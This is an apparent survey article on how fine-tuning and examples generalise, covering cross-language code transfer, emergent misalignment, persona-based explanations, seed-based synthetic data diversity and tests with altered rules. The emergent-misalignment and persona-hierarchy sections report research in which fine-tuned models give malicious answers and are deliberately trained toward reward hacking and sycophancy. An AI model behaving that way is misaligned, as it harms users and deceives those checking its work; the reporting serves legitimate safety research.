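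The gap between fine-tuning and prompting disappeared out of distribution, on languages other than the one that supplied the examples. Ghosh and colleagues made these languages by changing between one and five of the original grammar's rules, and both methods worked well only on the nearest to the original. This is a limit on transfer, but it isn't clearly a failure to learn, because the examples contain no information about the changed rules. A learner that knew the original grammar perfectly would have no reason to accept strings that break it.

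The two studies test different abilities. In the formal-language study, the test strings are of the same kind as the training strings, and repeated training on many examples helps a model learn their regularities. In the reversal tests, the model has to use a fact in a direction that did not appear in training.

### Nine examples in one programming language

Fine-tuning on very few examples can also change behaviour beyond those examples. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented functions, using nine Python examples per function that combined three paraphrases with three implementations. They adjusted all the weights over 36 passes through the examples, then asked the models for each function in nine other languages, including Java, Rust and Haskell.

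| Function | What it computes | Result for 3373 |
|---|---|---|
| vantril | How many different digits the number contains | 2 |
| thulep | The largest digit minus the smallest | 4 |
| kanex | The sum of the digits plus the number of digits | 20 |
| faromin | The sum of the different digits, after adding 1 to each | 12 |

The capable models learned each function well enough to write it consistently in more than one language. Christensen and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, which had little training on code, as a control. It learned the functions in Python but couldn't write them in any of the other languages, even those it knew.

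The new names refer to familiar calculations. Any strong coding model can already count the different digits in a number, so the nine examples mainly had to connect "vantril" with that ability. The transfer is therefore less surprising than it would be for a new algorithm, but it still shows that the training changed something other than the model's Python.

A separate experiment suggests that the languages share a representation of what a program does. Christensen and colleagues gave a model a prompt containing one program, followed by an instruction to write the same function. They copied the model's internal state at the instruction into a prompt without the program, and asked for the function in a specified language. They used only programs that the model could reproduce without attending to the original. Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B wrote correct code in 93%, 95% and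 98% of these cases, and never without the copied state. These rates are for one example in a prompt and don't measure the success of fine-tuning.

The copied state seems to describe the calculation in a way that isn't tied to one programming language. Familiar calculations also seem easier to carry over than arbitrary ones. When the researchers averaged the states that Gemma-4-31B formed from kanex programs in different languages, the model wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten target languages, leaving out the extra step.

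If requests for Python and for Java lead to similar internal states, a weight change that affects the response to one should also affect the response to the other, as the learning-dynamics equation predicts for inputs with a large kernel value. A reversed question about a celebrity doesn't benefit from this similarity, because the model must produce the name from the description, and training only taught it to produce the description after the name.

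### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful examples of one kind can also give harmful answers to other kinds of questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident when models they had trained to write code with security flaws gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to programming. Later researchers produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports.

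Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as text expressing unpopular tastes (a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, for example), can also cause emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even when training adjusts only a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. The paper distinguishes this effect from a loss of safety training, which makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model can give harmful advice even when the user has asked for nothing harmful.

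Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the spread follows a pattern. They fully fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, each time on one of four datasets, for 12 combinations of model and data. The datasets were narrow but had thousands of examples rather than a few, with 6,000 for insecure code, 5,000 for bad medical advice, and similar numbers for the other two.

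For testing, they took 822 real user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured each prompt's distance from the training data as

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot \mu}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

where $h(x)$ is a list of numbers from inside the original model when it reaches the last token of prompt $x$, and $\mu$ is the average of such lists over the training prompts. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

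Harmfulness fell with distance from the training prompts in all 12 cases. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the pattern didn't arise because the training prompts were close to questions that already drew harmful answers. The pattern also held on unfiltered prompts.

The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although many other layers showed the same trend.

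A prompt's distance from the training data may also reflect how open-ended the prompt is. "Write me a poem" leaves more room for a harmful answer than "translate this sentence". For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts were closer to the training data, which could explain part of the trend. For insecure code, open-endedness and distance were not strongly related, but the correlation with distance remained.

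### Changing the format and keeping the content

The form of the training data greatly affects how far fine-tuning changes behaviour. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as programming tasks. For example, they replaced a question about what music the model liked with an instruction to write a function called preferred_music_style, and the answer became a function that returned a sentence about recorder solos. They also rewrote insecure code as requests for advice with conversational answers.

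Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Training data written as requests for advice, which resemble ordinary questions to a chatbot, caused more misalignment than data written as code. A model can thus learn much the same content but apply it in different places, depending on the format of the training data. A trainer who tests a fine-tuned model only on prompts in a different format from the training data could miss most of the misalignment.

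Distance from the training data doesn't explain every change in behaviour. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, but it could greatly change the harmfulness rating. Across the four models examined, the average spread between versions of the same question ranged from 52 to 74 points. Distance didn't predict these changes, or those caused by paraphrasing. Li and colleagues did better with a direction in the original model's activations that they fitted to the fine-tuned model's ratings, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting that direction requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can't give a warning before training.

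### The persona explanation

A popular explanation is that the model learned something like a badly behaved character from its pretraining text, which includes many such characters. Training on harmful answers strengthens this persona, which then influences other answers. This would explain why training on thousands of examples of insecure code can affect unrelated conversations. A small change to one shared feature would be enough, which fits the success of rank-1 adapters.

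Models trained on different harmful data share some internal changes. Earlier, Soligo and colleagues compared activations during aligned and misaligned answers and found that they differed in very similar directions across separately trained models. Adding or removing such a direction changed how misaligned the models were. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much they contributed to this kind of direction and found that three of the top five were at the same locations in every fine-tuned model.

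Li and colleagues found that the similarity between directions depends on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For medical advice and insecure code, it was −0.04. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing that model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

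They also made four models harmful in other ways and compared the results on 2,000 unfiltered prompts. All the fine-tuned versions in this comparison were trained on insecure code.

| Method | Average correlation with distance | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| An instruction to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight demonstrations of evil answers in the prompt | 0.43 | 17.5 |

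Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona, but their averages combine very different results across models. With the evil instruction, the correlation with distance was −0.66 in Olmo and 0.69 in Gemma-3-27B. Fine-tuning Olmo gave a correlation of −0.65, so prompting produced almost the same decline with distance in that model.

The results rule out a persona that takes over equally in every conversation, but not one that becomes active more easily in contexts resembling the training data. Such a persona would produce the same decline with distance from that data, and it need not behave like the one an explicit instruction brings out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists two other explanations, one based on the intent or context that the data implies and one on the training process itself, and leaves the question open.

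### The context in which training takes place

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, use personas to explain why some changes from fine-tuning spread to other contexts and others don't. They propose that a chatbot's default persona, the helpful assistant it adopts without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under other instructions. If so, training in a context close to the default should change behaviour everywhere, while training under an unusual instruction should have a more local effect.

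The first experiment showed that a model's default behaviour can partly survive contrary instructions. Qwen3-4B originally refused every harmful request in the test. After fine-tuning without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), it accepted every one. Telling the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests lowered its acceptance rate from 100% to 26%, while telling the original model to accept them raised its rate from 0% to 76%.

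To test the main idea, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. One behaviour was mentioning goblins in every answer. Another was reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones. The narrowness of a change is

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \overline{B}_{\text{other}}$$

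where $B_{\text{train}}$ is how often the behaviour occurs under the training prompt and $\overline{B}_{\text{other}}$ is its average rate under the others. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under the training prompt and 30% elsewhere, the narrowness is 60 points.

Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each system prompt, averaged the activations, and measured how far each average was from the one for the default prompt. The change from fine-tuning tended to be narrower when this distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Their measure compares the training context with the model's ordinary state, whereas the misalignment study by Li and colleagues compared test prompts with the training data.

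They also deliberately changed the distance. They first trained a model under a "playful" prompt to give the responses that another prompt would produce on unrelated web text, then taught it one of the behaviours under the playful prompt. The last three columns show how narrow the behaviour was, in points.

| First stage | Distance from the default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
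| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Match the default prompt | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Match an "amnesiac" prompt | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Match a "competitor" prompt | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Moving the playful context close to the default made every behaviour spread more widely. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the training data in the second stage stayed the same. But something besides distance from the default must matter too, because goblins spread more widely from the competitor version than from the amnesiac one, even though the competitor version was farther from the default.

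The same idea suggests a way to limit changes in behaviour. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that discourages training from altering a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Lin and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, a model that ignores a changed instruction, by varying the instructions in the fine-tuning data.

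### Predicting the spread from what the model already represents

Human descriptions poorly predict which behaviours will change together. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters towards 49 values, one at a time. Each training run used either 4,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses or a set built from 5,000 prompts. They then measured how each run changed the model's choices on 66 values.

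The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one affected the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing examples of behaviour worked better. The best methods used the models' own activations when they applied a value in context, and reached a correlation of 0.45, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. A similarity score is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first. This asymmetry accounts for little of the gap, because the measured effects still had a correlation of about 0.89 with their averages over the two directions. A developer could use the measure to choose which side effects to test for first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the tests.

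The predictions are much better for factual knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built new facts on ones that models had already learned. They took a relation, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned each continent an arbitrary animal. A model might be trained that Paris goes with "crab", without any mention of Europe, and then be tested on which animal goes with Munich. Each relation had at least 25 training subjects, such as places, and each subject appeared in four differently worded prompts.

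All eleven models (2 to 27 billion parameters) learned their training facts perfectly, but whether they gave the right animal for new subjects depended on the relation. The researchers had previously trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums, to predict the continent from the original model's activations for the place name. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on new subjects at between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after accounting for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the subjects were and how large the relation was.

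A model can therefore state a fact but fail to use it when generalising from new training data. If it can state that Paris and Munich are both in Europe, but its representations of the cities don't make this easy to extract, training it on Paris may not help much with Munich. The fine-tuned models' mistakes support this explanation. For example, when a model answered with Asia's animal for Munich, Asia was more likely to be among the probe's top answers for Munich than among the original model's top answers.

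These are correlations, so some other property of the relations might explain both the probe's accuracy and the generalisation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested for a cause in very small models. They trained 278 six-layer transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities, using cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixtures of the two groups.

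The models' pretraining losses, a measure of prediction error, were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind was a poor predictor of failure on the mixed groups. The median model scored 89% on the familiar kind, and models that failed on the mixed groups often did as well on it as the others.

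When the researchers added each city's true coordinates to a model's internal state, accuracy on mixed groups rose from 17% to 90%. With shuffled coordinates, accuracy stayed at 17%, so the gain depended on the correct coordinates and not merely on a consistent label for each city. The researchers also trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representations, which raised their accuracy after fine-tuning to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left their accuracy at about 7%, even though their predictions on ordinary pretraining text had moved closer to the good model's.

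Yang and Park repeated the transfer with Pythia models, whose developers had pretrained several versions from different random starts. On questions that required two steps of inference, copying a strong version's deep-layer representations into a weak one raised the accuracy of Pythia-160M from 26% to 40%. It also helped Pythia-410M in 22 of 24 settings. Copying early-layer representations did not help. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the choice of random start matters as much in a frontier model. But the experiments are a reason not to rely on pretraining loss alone, or on scores on questions like those in the fine-tuning data, to predict how a model will generalise.

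## Generating new items from seed examples

Most of the tests described so far have correct answers, so a model that stays too close to its examples makes mistakes that can be counted. People also give a model examples, called seed examples, to get more items like them, such as exam questions, product ideas or training data for another model. This task has no single correct output, and a set of items can be repetitive even if each one is good.

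Repetitive output has two common causes. The model may imitate the seeds' wording, subject or structure. It may also tend to produce typical outputs, and so repeat itself even without seeds. Using different seeds can reduce the imitation, but removing the seeds does not correct the model's tendency towards typical outputs.

### Measuring closeness to the seeds

The usual measure of closeness is an output's highest similarity to any seed. For an output $y$ and a set of seeds $S$, it is

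$$\text{closeness}(y) = \max_{s \in S}\; \text{sim}(y, s)$$

ROUGE-L measures the similarity of two texts by finding the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both, allowing gaps. If the texts have $m$ and $n$ words and the series has $c$, the score is $2c/(m+n)$.

Suppose a seed is "Write a short poem about the sea". The output "Write a short story about the moon" shares five words with it in order, and both have seven words, so it scores 10/14, or 0.71. The output "Compose verses describing the ocean" means almost the same as the seed but shares only "the", so it scores 2/12, or 0.17.

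An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity. This is meant to keep differences in wording from affecting the comparison, but wording still affects embeddings. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example in which two people recommended eating plenty of fruit in different words, and their recommendations had a similarity of only 0.37. Two different products generated by a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71 because their descriptions mentioned the same features.

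A high score doesn't prove that the seeds caused the output to resemble them. To test this, an experimenter needs real items that weren't used as seeds and outputs that the same model generated without seeds. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Set of items | Average highest similarity to a seed | Average similarity to one another |
|---|---|---|
| Generated with seeds | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Generated without seeds | 0.35 | 0.35 |
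| Real, held out | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In this case, the seeds raise closeness by 0.10. Even without seeds, the outputs are 0.10 closer to the seeds than real items are, because the model's typical outputs happen to resemble them. Removing the seeds would reduce closeness, but the last column shows that the model repeats itself more without them.

Comparing the highest similarity between an output and any seed is fair only if the number of seeds is the same in each case, because the highest of 175 similarities will usually be greater than the highest of eight, even if the seeds had no influence.

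### Self-Instruct and its 175 seeds

With *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) made this kind of generation a standard way to produce training data. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. They then repeatedly prompted the largest GPT-3 model for new instructions, each time showing it six from the human-written tasks and two it had generated earlier. They kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. This filter would reject the story about the moon in the example above but keep the verses about the ocean. The process produced 52,445 instructions.

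Wang and colleagues plotted each generated instruction's highest similarity to a seed and concluded that a good number had little overlap with the seeds. However, the filter had already removed the closest matches, so the unfiltered output was closer to the seeds than the plot suggests. The plot also can't show how much of the remaining overlap the seeds caused without a run that used no seeds for comparison. Each prompt showed only six of the 175 human-written seeds, which allows a simple check. If the seeds in a prompt made the output more like them, the output should be closer to those six than to six others chosen at random.

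Wang and colleagues compared each seed with its closest match in two sets of human-written test instructions. The average similarity was 0.21 for one set and 0.34 for the other, so a score of about 0.3 is not evidence of copying.

The experiment also revealed a preference already present in GPT-3. When it had to invent inputs for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences. Wang and colleagues got a better balance by having it choose the label first and then write a matching input. In a sample of 200 generated tasks, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the tasks had an instruction, input and output that were all acceptable.

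*REFINE-AF* (Roy, Ray and colleagues, 2025) used the same 175 seeds, the same mixture of eight instructions and the same filter with three smaller models. Each model generated 15,000 instructions. Llama-2-7B's contained 828 different verb-object pairs, such as "write" and "poem", while Mistral-7B's contained 467. Because the seeds were identical, the difference in variety must come from the models.

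Roy and colleagues also compared these instructions with the ones from Self-Instruct. On average, each instruction's similarity to its closest match was about 0.62, which they take as a sign that small models can write good instructions. Shared seeds or a shared tendency to produce common tasks could explain the similarity equally well. Almost any ordinary request will also have a fairly close match among more than 50,000 instructions.

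### Repetition without any seeds

In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for a batch of five items in each of 200 separate conversations. The prompts contained no seed examples, and the model couldn't see its earlier output. The researchers counted an item from the last 50 batches as a near-duplicate if its embedding had a similarity above 0.85 to that of any item from the first 50 batches. In those last 50 batches, near-duplicates made up 34% of exam questions in biology and computer science, 8.4% of creative writing prompts and 4% of ideas about sustainable packaging.

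New items become rarer because the collection of earlier ones keeps growing. Lingo and Chhajer call this a progressive loss of diversity, but the model doesn't change between the first conversation and the last, so any two groups of 50 batches should overlap about as much as any other two. The result still shows that the model strongly favors certain exam questions, and seeds can't have caused that.

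Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time. To avoid the problem with embeddings, they sorted every idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it served and the form of the product, using 28 categories in total. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of area, need and form, compared with 89 for GPT-4o's.

Much of the difference was already present in the first ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, covered only 4.2. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so nearly all its sessions began with ideas in the same categories.

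Within a session, people and GPT-4o added new categories at the same rate, about 1.02 per idea. An idea could add at most three, and Deng and colleagues interpret the low rate as fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones. But repeats become more likely as a list grows, even if the ideas don't influence one another. If ideas were independent and every category were equally likely, the rate would be only about 1.75.

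The same figures suggest that seeing its own earlier ideas can help a model avoid repetition. At 1.02 new categories per idea, ten ideas from one session cover about 12 categories. For people, this is fewer than the 14.3 from ten separate first ideas, but for GPT-4o it is more than the 8.7 from ten separate sessions.

### How fine-tuning reduces variety

Part of a model's tendency to produce typical outputs comes from training after pretraining. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models with low-rank adapters on Alpaca, a general collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers. They generated several stories for each prompt and measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases between a model's answers to the same prompt. Scores range from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more variety.

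| Model | Before | After standard fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 11.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 12.7 |

Standard fine-tuning roughly doubled the overlap in five of the six models. The exception, Qwen3-8B, had already been through other training and kept producing reasoning instead of a story. Fine-tuning also raised the quality ratings of every model, for example from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5 for Mistral-12B, so some of the original variety may have been incoherent text.

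A demonstration gives one answer to a request that has many good ones, and the standard objective keeps raising that answer's probability at the expense of the others. TOFU, the alternative that Klypa and Cherednichenko propose, weakens this pressure in two ways. It multiplies each training step by

$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the correct token and $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 2$, the factor is about 1 when $p$ is 0.3 and only 0.03 when $p$ is 0.9, so training concentrates on less common patterns that the model hasn't learned yet.

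TOFU also calculates the error from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. For instance, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, squaring and rescaling them gives 94% and 6%. The error calculated from the sharpened probabilities is small, so training changes the second token's probability little.

TOFU brought the overlap close to its original level in the first five models, and lowered quality by only 0.1 to 0.2 points compared with standard fine-tuning. Another objective would have ranked first on variety alone because it cut the overlap to about 4, but quality fell to between 2.1 and 3.4.

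### How a cue in the prompt attracts the outputs

Deng and colleagues also ran sessions in which GPT-4o took on a persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Like a seed example, a persona is text in the prompt that outputs can come to resemble, so the sessions without a persona are needed for comparison.

The 99 personas raised the number of combinations from 89 to 208, the same as for people. But within each session, new categories appeared more slowly, at 0.88 per idea instead of 1.02. Each persona gave the outputs a different starting point and then kept them closer to it. Using many different cues can therefore broaden a collection even though each cue narrows its own outputs.

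Unusual wording had a similar effect in *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 81 design problems. Adding a surprising adjective to a problem moved the ideas further from the models' usual ones but made them less varied.

People also tend to stay close to examples they see. According to the review in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), designers who can see the leading entries in a contest produce better but much less original work, on average, than designers in contests where entries are hidden. Someone who wants more items of proven quality may therefore accept some closeness to the seeds.

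### Changing the seeds or rewriting real documents

If outputs stay close to the cue in the prompt, a possible remedy is to use a different cue in each prompt. Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025). Each prompt contained several randomly chosen real stories and one topic from a list. They varied the length of the list to make seven datasets of 30,000 stories, fine-tuned models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, and measured how well the models predicted real stories.

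Data generated from longer lists of topics was more varied and gave better predictions, but training on real stories worked better at every level of variety. The most varied dataset was also the furthest from the real stories, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 3.02, compared with 2.45 for the least varied. Every dataset used randomly chosen seed stories, so the experiment measures the benefit of changing the topics, not the seeds.

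A model's tendency to stay close to its examples is useful when the task is to rewrite them. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously offensive discussion board to remove the abuse and keep the rest. Each output stays close to its source by design, so the collection can be as varied as the sources. In samples of 10,000, the average overlap in two-word sequences was 0.0037 for the original messages and 0.0038 for the rewritten ones. Conversations that Gemini wrote without a source had an overlap of 0.012, about three times as much.

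The conversations without a source weren't about the same subjects, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of rewriting alone. But the rewritten messages kept nearly all of the original variety, and their average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. The method needs a real document for every output and can take a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third as much as training a model on it.

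### Showing the model what it has already written

A much cheaper method is to request several items in one prompt, so that the earlier items are in the model's context as it writes the later ones. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) used GPT-4.1-nano to generate software requirements for four classification tasks, with 500 examples per label. Asking for 20 at a time instead of one lowered the average similarity between examples by 22% to 28%.

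Classifiers trained on the data also scored between 6 and 44 points higher on real requirements, measured by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The method needs only a twentieth as many calls to the model. In contrast, automatically revising the prompt to maximise variety made the wording more diverse but had mixed effects on the classifiers.

Lingo and Chhajer extended this kind of memory across conversations. Their program rejects any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.85. It also rewrites the prompt for each batch to list recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories. The method costs about $0.50 per 1,000 ideas. Near-duplicates fell to zero, which was inevitable because the filter and the measure use the same threshold.

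Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are better evidence that changing the prompts helps. The filter rejected 30.1% of the model's packaging ideas when the prompt stayed the same and 11.0% when it changed, so the model itself produced fewer duplicates with changing prompts. The program also asks the model to rate how obvious each idea is and discards those rated obvious. These ratings barely correlated with how typical the ideas were (−0.07).

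Strict limits on similarity between items can leave too little training data. In one test with exam questions, a classifier trained on 54 examples had an F1 of 12.7%. Raising the similarity limit to 0.90 left 164 examples and increased F1 to 44.9%. The same change lowered F1 on packaging ideas from 30.5% to 14.2%, partly because the classifier then had to distinguish 22 categories instead of nine.

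### Listing short ideas and asking for departures

Deng and colleagues also had the model write ten short titles and revise them to be bolder and more distinct from one another before expanding them. A detailed first idea gives later ones more text to imitate than a short title does. Each row of the table covers 83 people or sessions, except the row for personas alone, which covers 99.

| Source of ideas | Combinations covered | New categories per idea |
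|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, titles first | 152 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o with personas | 208 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o with personas, titles first | 240 | 1.07 |
| People | 196 | 1.02 |
| People, titles first | 184 | 1.04 |

The two methods worked best together because titles helped within a session and personas gave the sessions different starting points. The procedure combines short titles with an explicit request for differences, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The additional gain over personas alone was smaller when the model still produced its ideas one at a time.

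Deng and colleagues conclude that the procedure helps models but not people, although the instructions differed slightly. The model had to make its ideas different from one another, while people had to make each idea different from its own first version, which doesn't necessarily make the set more varied. The study also doesn't establish how the extra variety affects the ideas' usefulness.

Asking directly for unusual ideas can also work. Carichon and colleagues compared 25 prompts, including some based on established creativity methods such as brainstorming. Short prompts that asked for wild ideas, or for ideas outside the usual categories, were among those that moved the output furthest from what the models wrote under ordinary instructions. More elaborate methods often did no better. The scores measure only distance from ordinary ideas, so an impractical suggestion could score as well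 as a good one.

These prompts contained no seed examples, so they asked the models to depart from their own habits. An instruction to avoid seed examples might work differently. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people borrowed from examples even when told not to, but models may follow such an instruction better.

The five models tested in IDEAFix came from different companies, but their ideas were similar to one another under every kind of prompt and heavily emphasized digital technology. Asking several models the same question may therefore add less variety than giving one model several different starting points.

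## Tests with rules the model has not met before

A model may answer a test question correctly because the question, or one very like it, appeared in its pretraining text, and not because it worked out the rule from its examples. For most large models, outsiders don't know what that text contains. Published benchmarks can also leak into the training data of later models, a problem called contamination.

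Researchers have three main ways to work around not knowing a model's pretraining data. They can train a small model on data they generated themselves, so that they know everything it has seen. They can also alter a familiar rule so that the memorised answer is wrong, or invent a new rule. Each method has limits. Researchers may learn little about large models from a small one, and a model given an altered rule still has a strong tendency to follow the original. Invented rules usually consist of familiar parts, such as counting or moving along a row.

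### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on problems about strings of letters. The problems use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each problem names two operations to apply in order, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

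The models solved every problem of the kinds they had trained on and almost none of any other kind. In one test, training covered every sequence except F2 followed by F2. The models wrote the correct intermediate string every time, but only 0.01% of the final answers were right. Another model, trained only on F1 followed by F2, was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, which should give HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2, as it had in training, and answered HFCU.

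String length mattered just as much. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and one gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem.

The researchers then fine-tuned two pretrained models on two-step problems. These are the percentages of problems for which everything the model wrote was correct:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
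| Same kind as the fine-tuning data | 100 | 100 |
| New sequence of familiar operations | 8.5 | 0.01 |
| One operation instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations instead of two | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5% noise in the query | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| 30% noise in the query | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The noise often changes the problem itself, although it is meant to test changes in format. In one example, the researchers deleted one of the two operations from the query and expected the result of the other, which is a change in length. Noise in other parts of the prompt had less effect, which suggests that the models handled superficial changes better.

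Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a brittle mirage outside the training distribution. Their training data had almost no variety, which is a better objection to this conclusion than model size alone, since they found the same pattern at every size. The models saw at most a few sequences of operations, whereas small networks in the regression experiments needed thousands of tasks before they could solve new ones. Pruthi and colleagues' three-layer transformers, which also wrote out each step, were nearly perfect on new sequences when trained on a random selection of other sequences.

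A similar objection applies to the fine-tuned models. Each processed about 3 million examples (24,000 steps of 128), all with two operations. Training that narrow could teach a capable model to ignore the part of the query that never varied, as happened with the fixed instructions in Sokoban, so the results don't show what the model could do before fine-tuning. The problem was also easy to fix in the models trained from scratch, which quickly learned a missing sequence when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

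The paper also offers a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test distribution, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples and $B$ is the largest possible error. $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When the test consists entirely of a sequence that never occurs in training, $\Delta$ is 1. The theorem then says only that the error is at most $2B$ or a little more, which is true of any model, including a perfect one. It allows the failures but doesn't predict them.

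Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this distance for large models whose training data is unknown. Their experiments are good evidence that writing out steps doesn't overcome the limits of very narrow training, but weak evidence about models with broad pretraining.

### Arithmetic with altered rules

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from the GSM8K word problems and changes the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. One rule adds a constant to every result, so 123 + 10 might equal 138. Others make the plus sign mean multiplication, reverse the digits of every number or make the result negative. A program generates new problems for each test, so leaked answers would be of little use.

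| Model | No demonstrations | 8 | 512 | Rule stated, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 83.5 |
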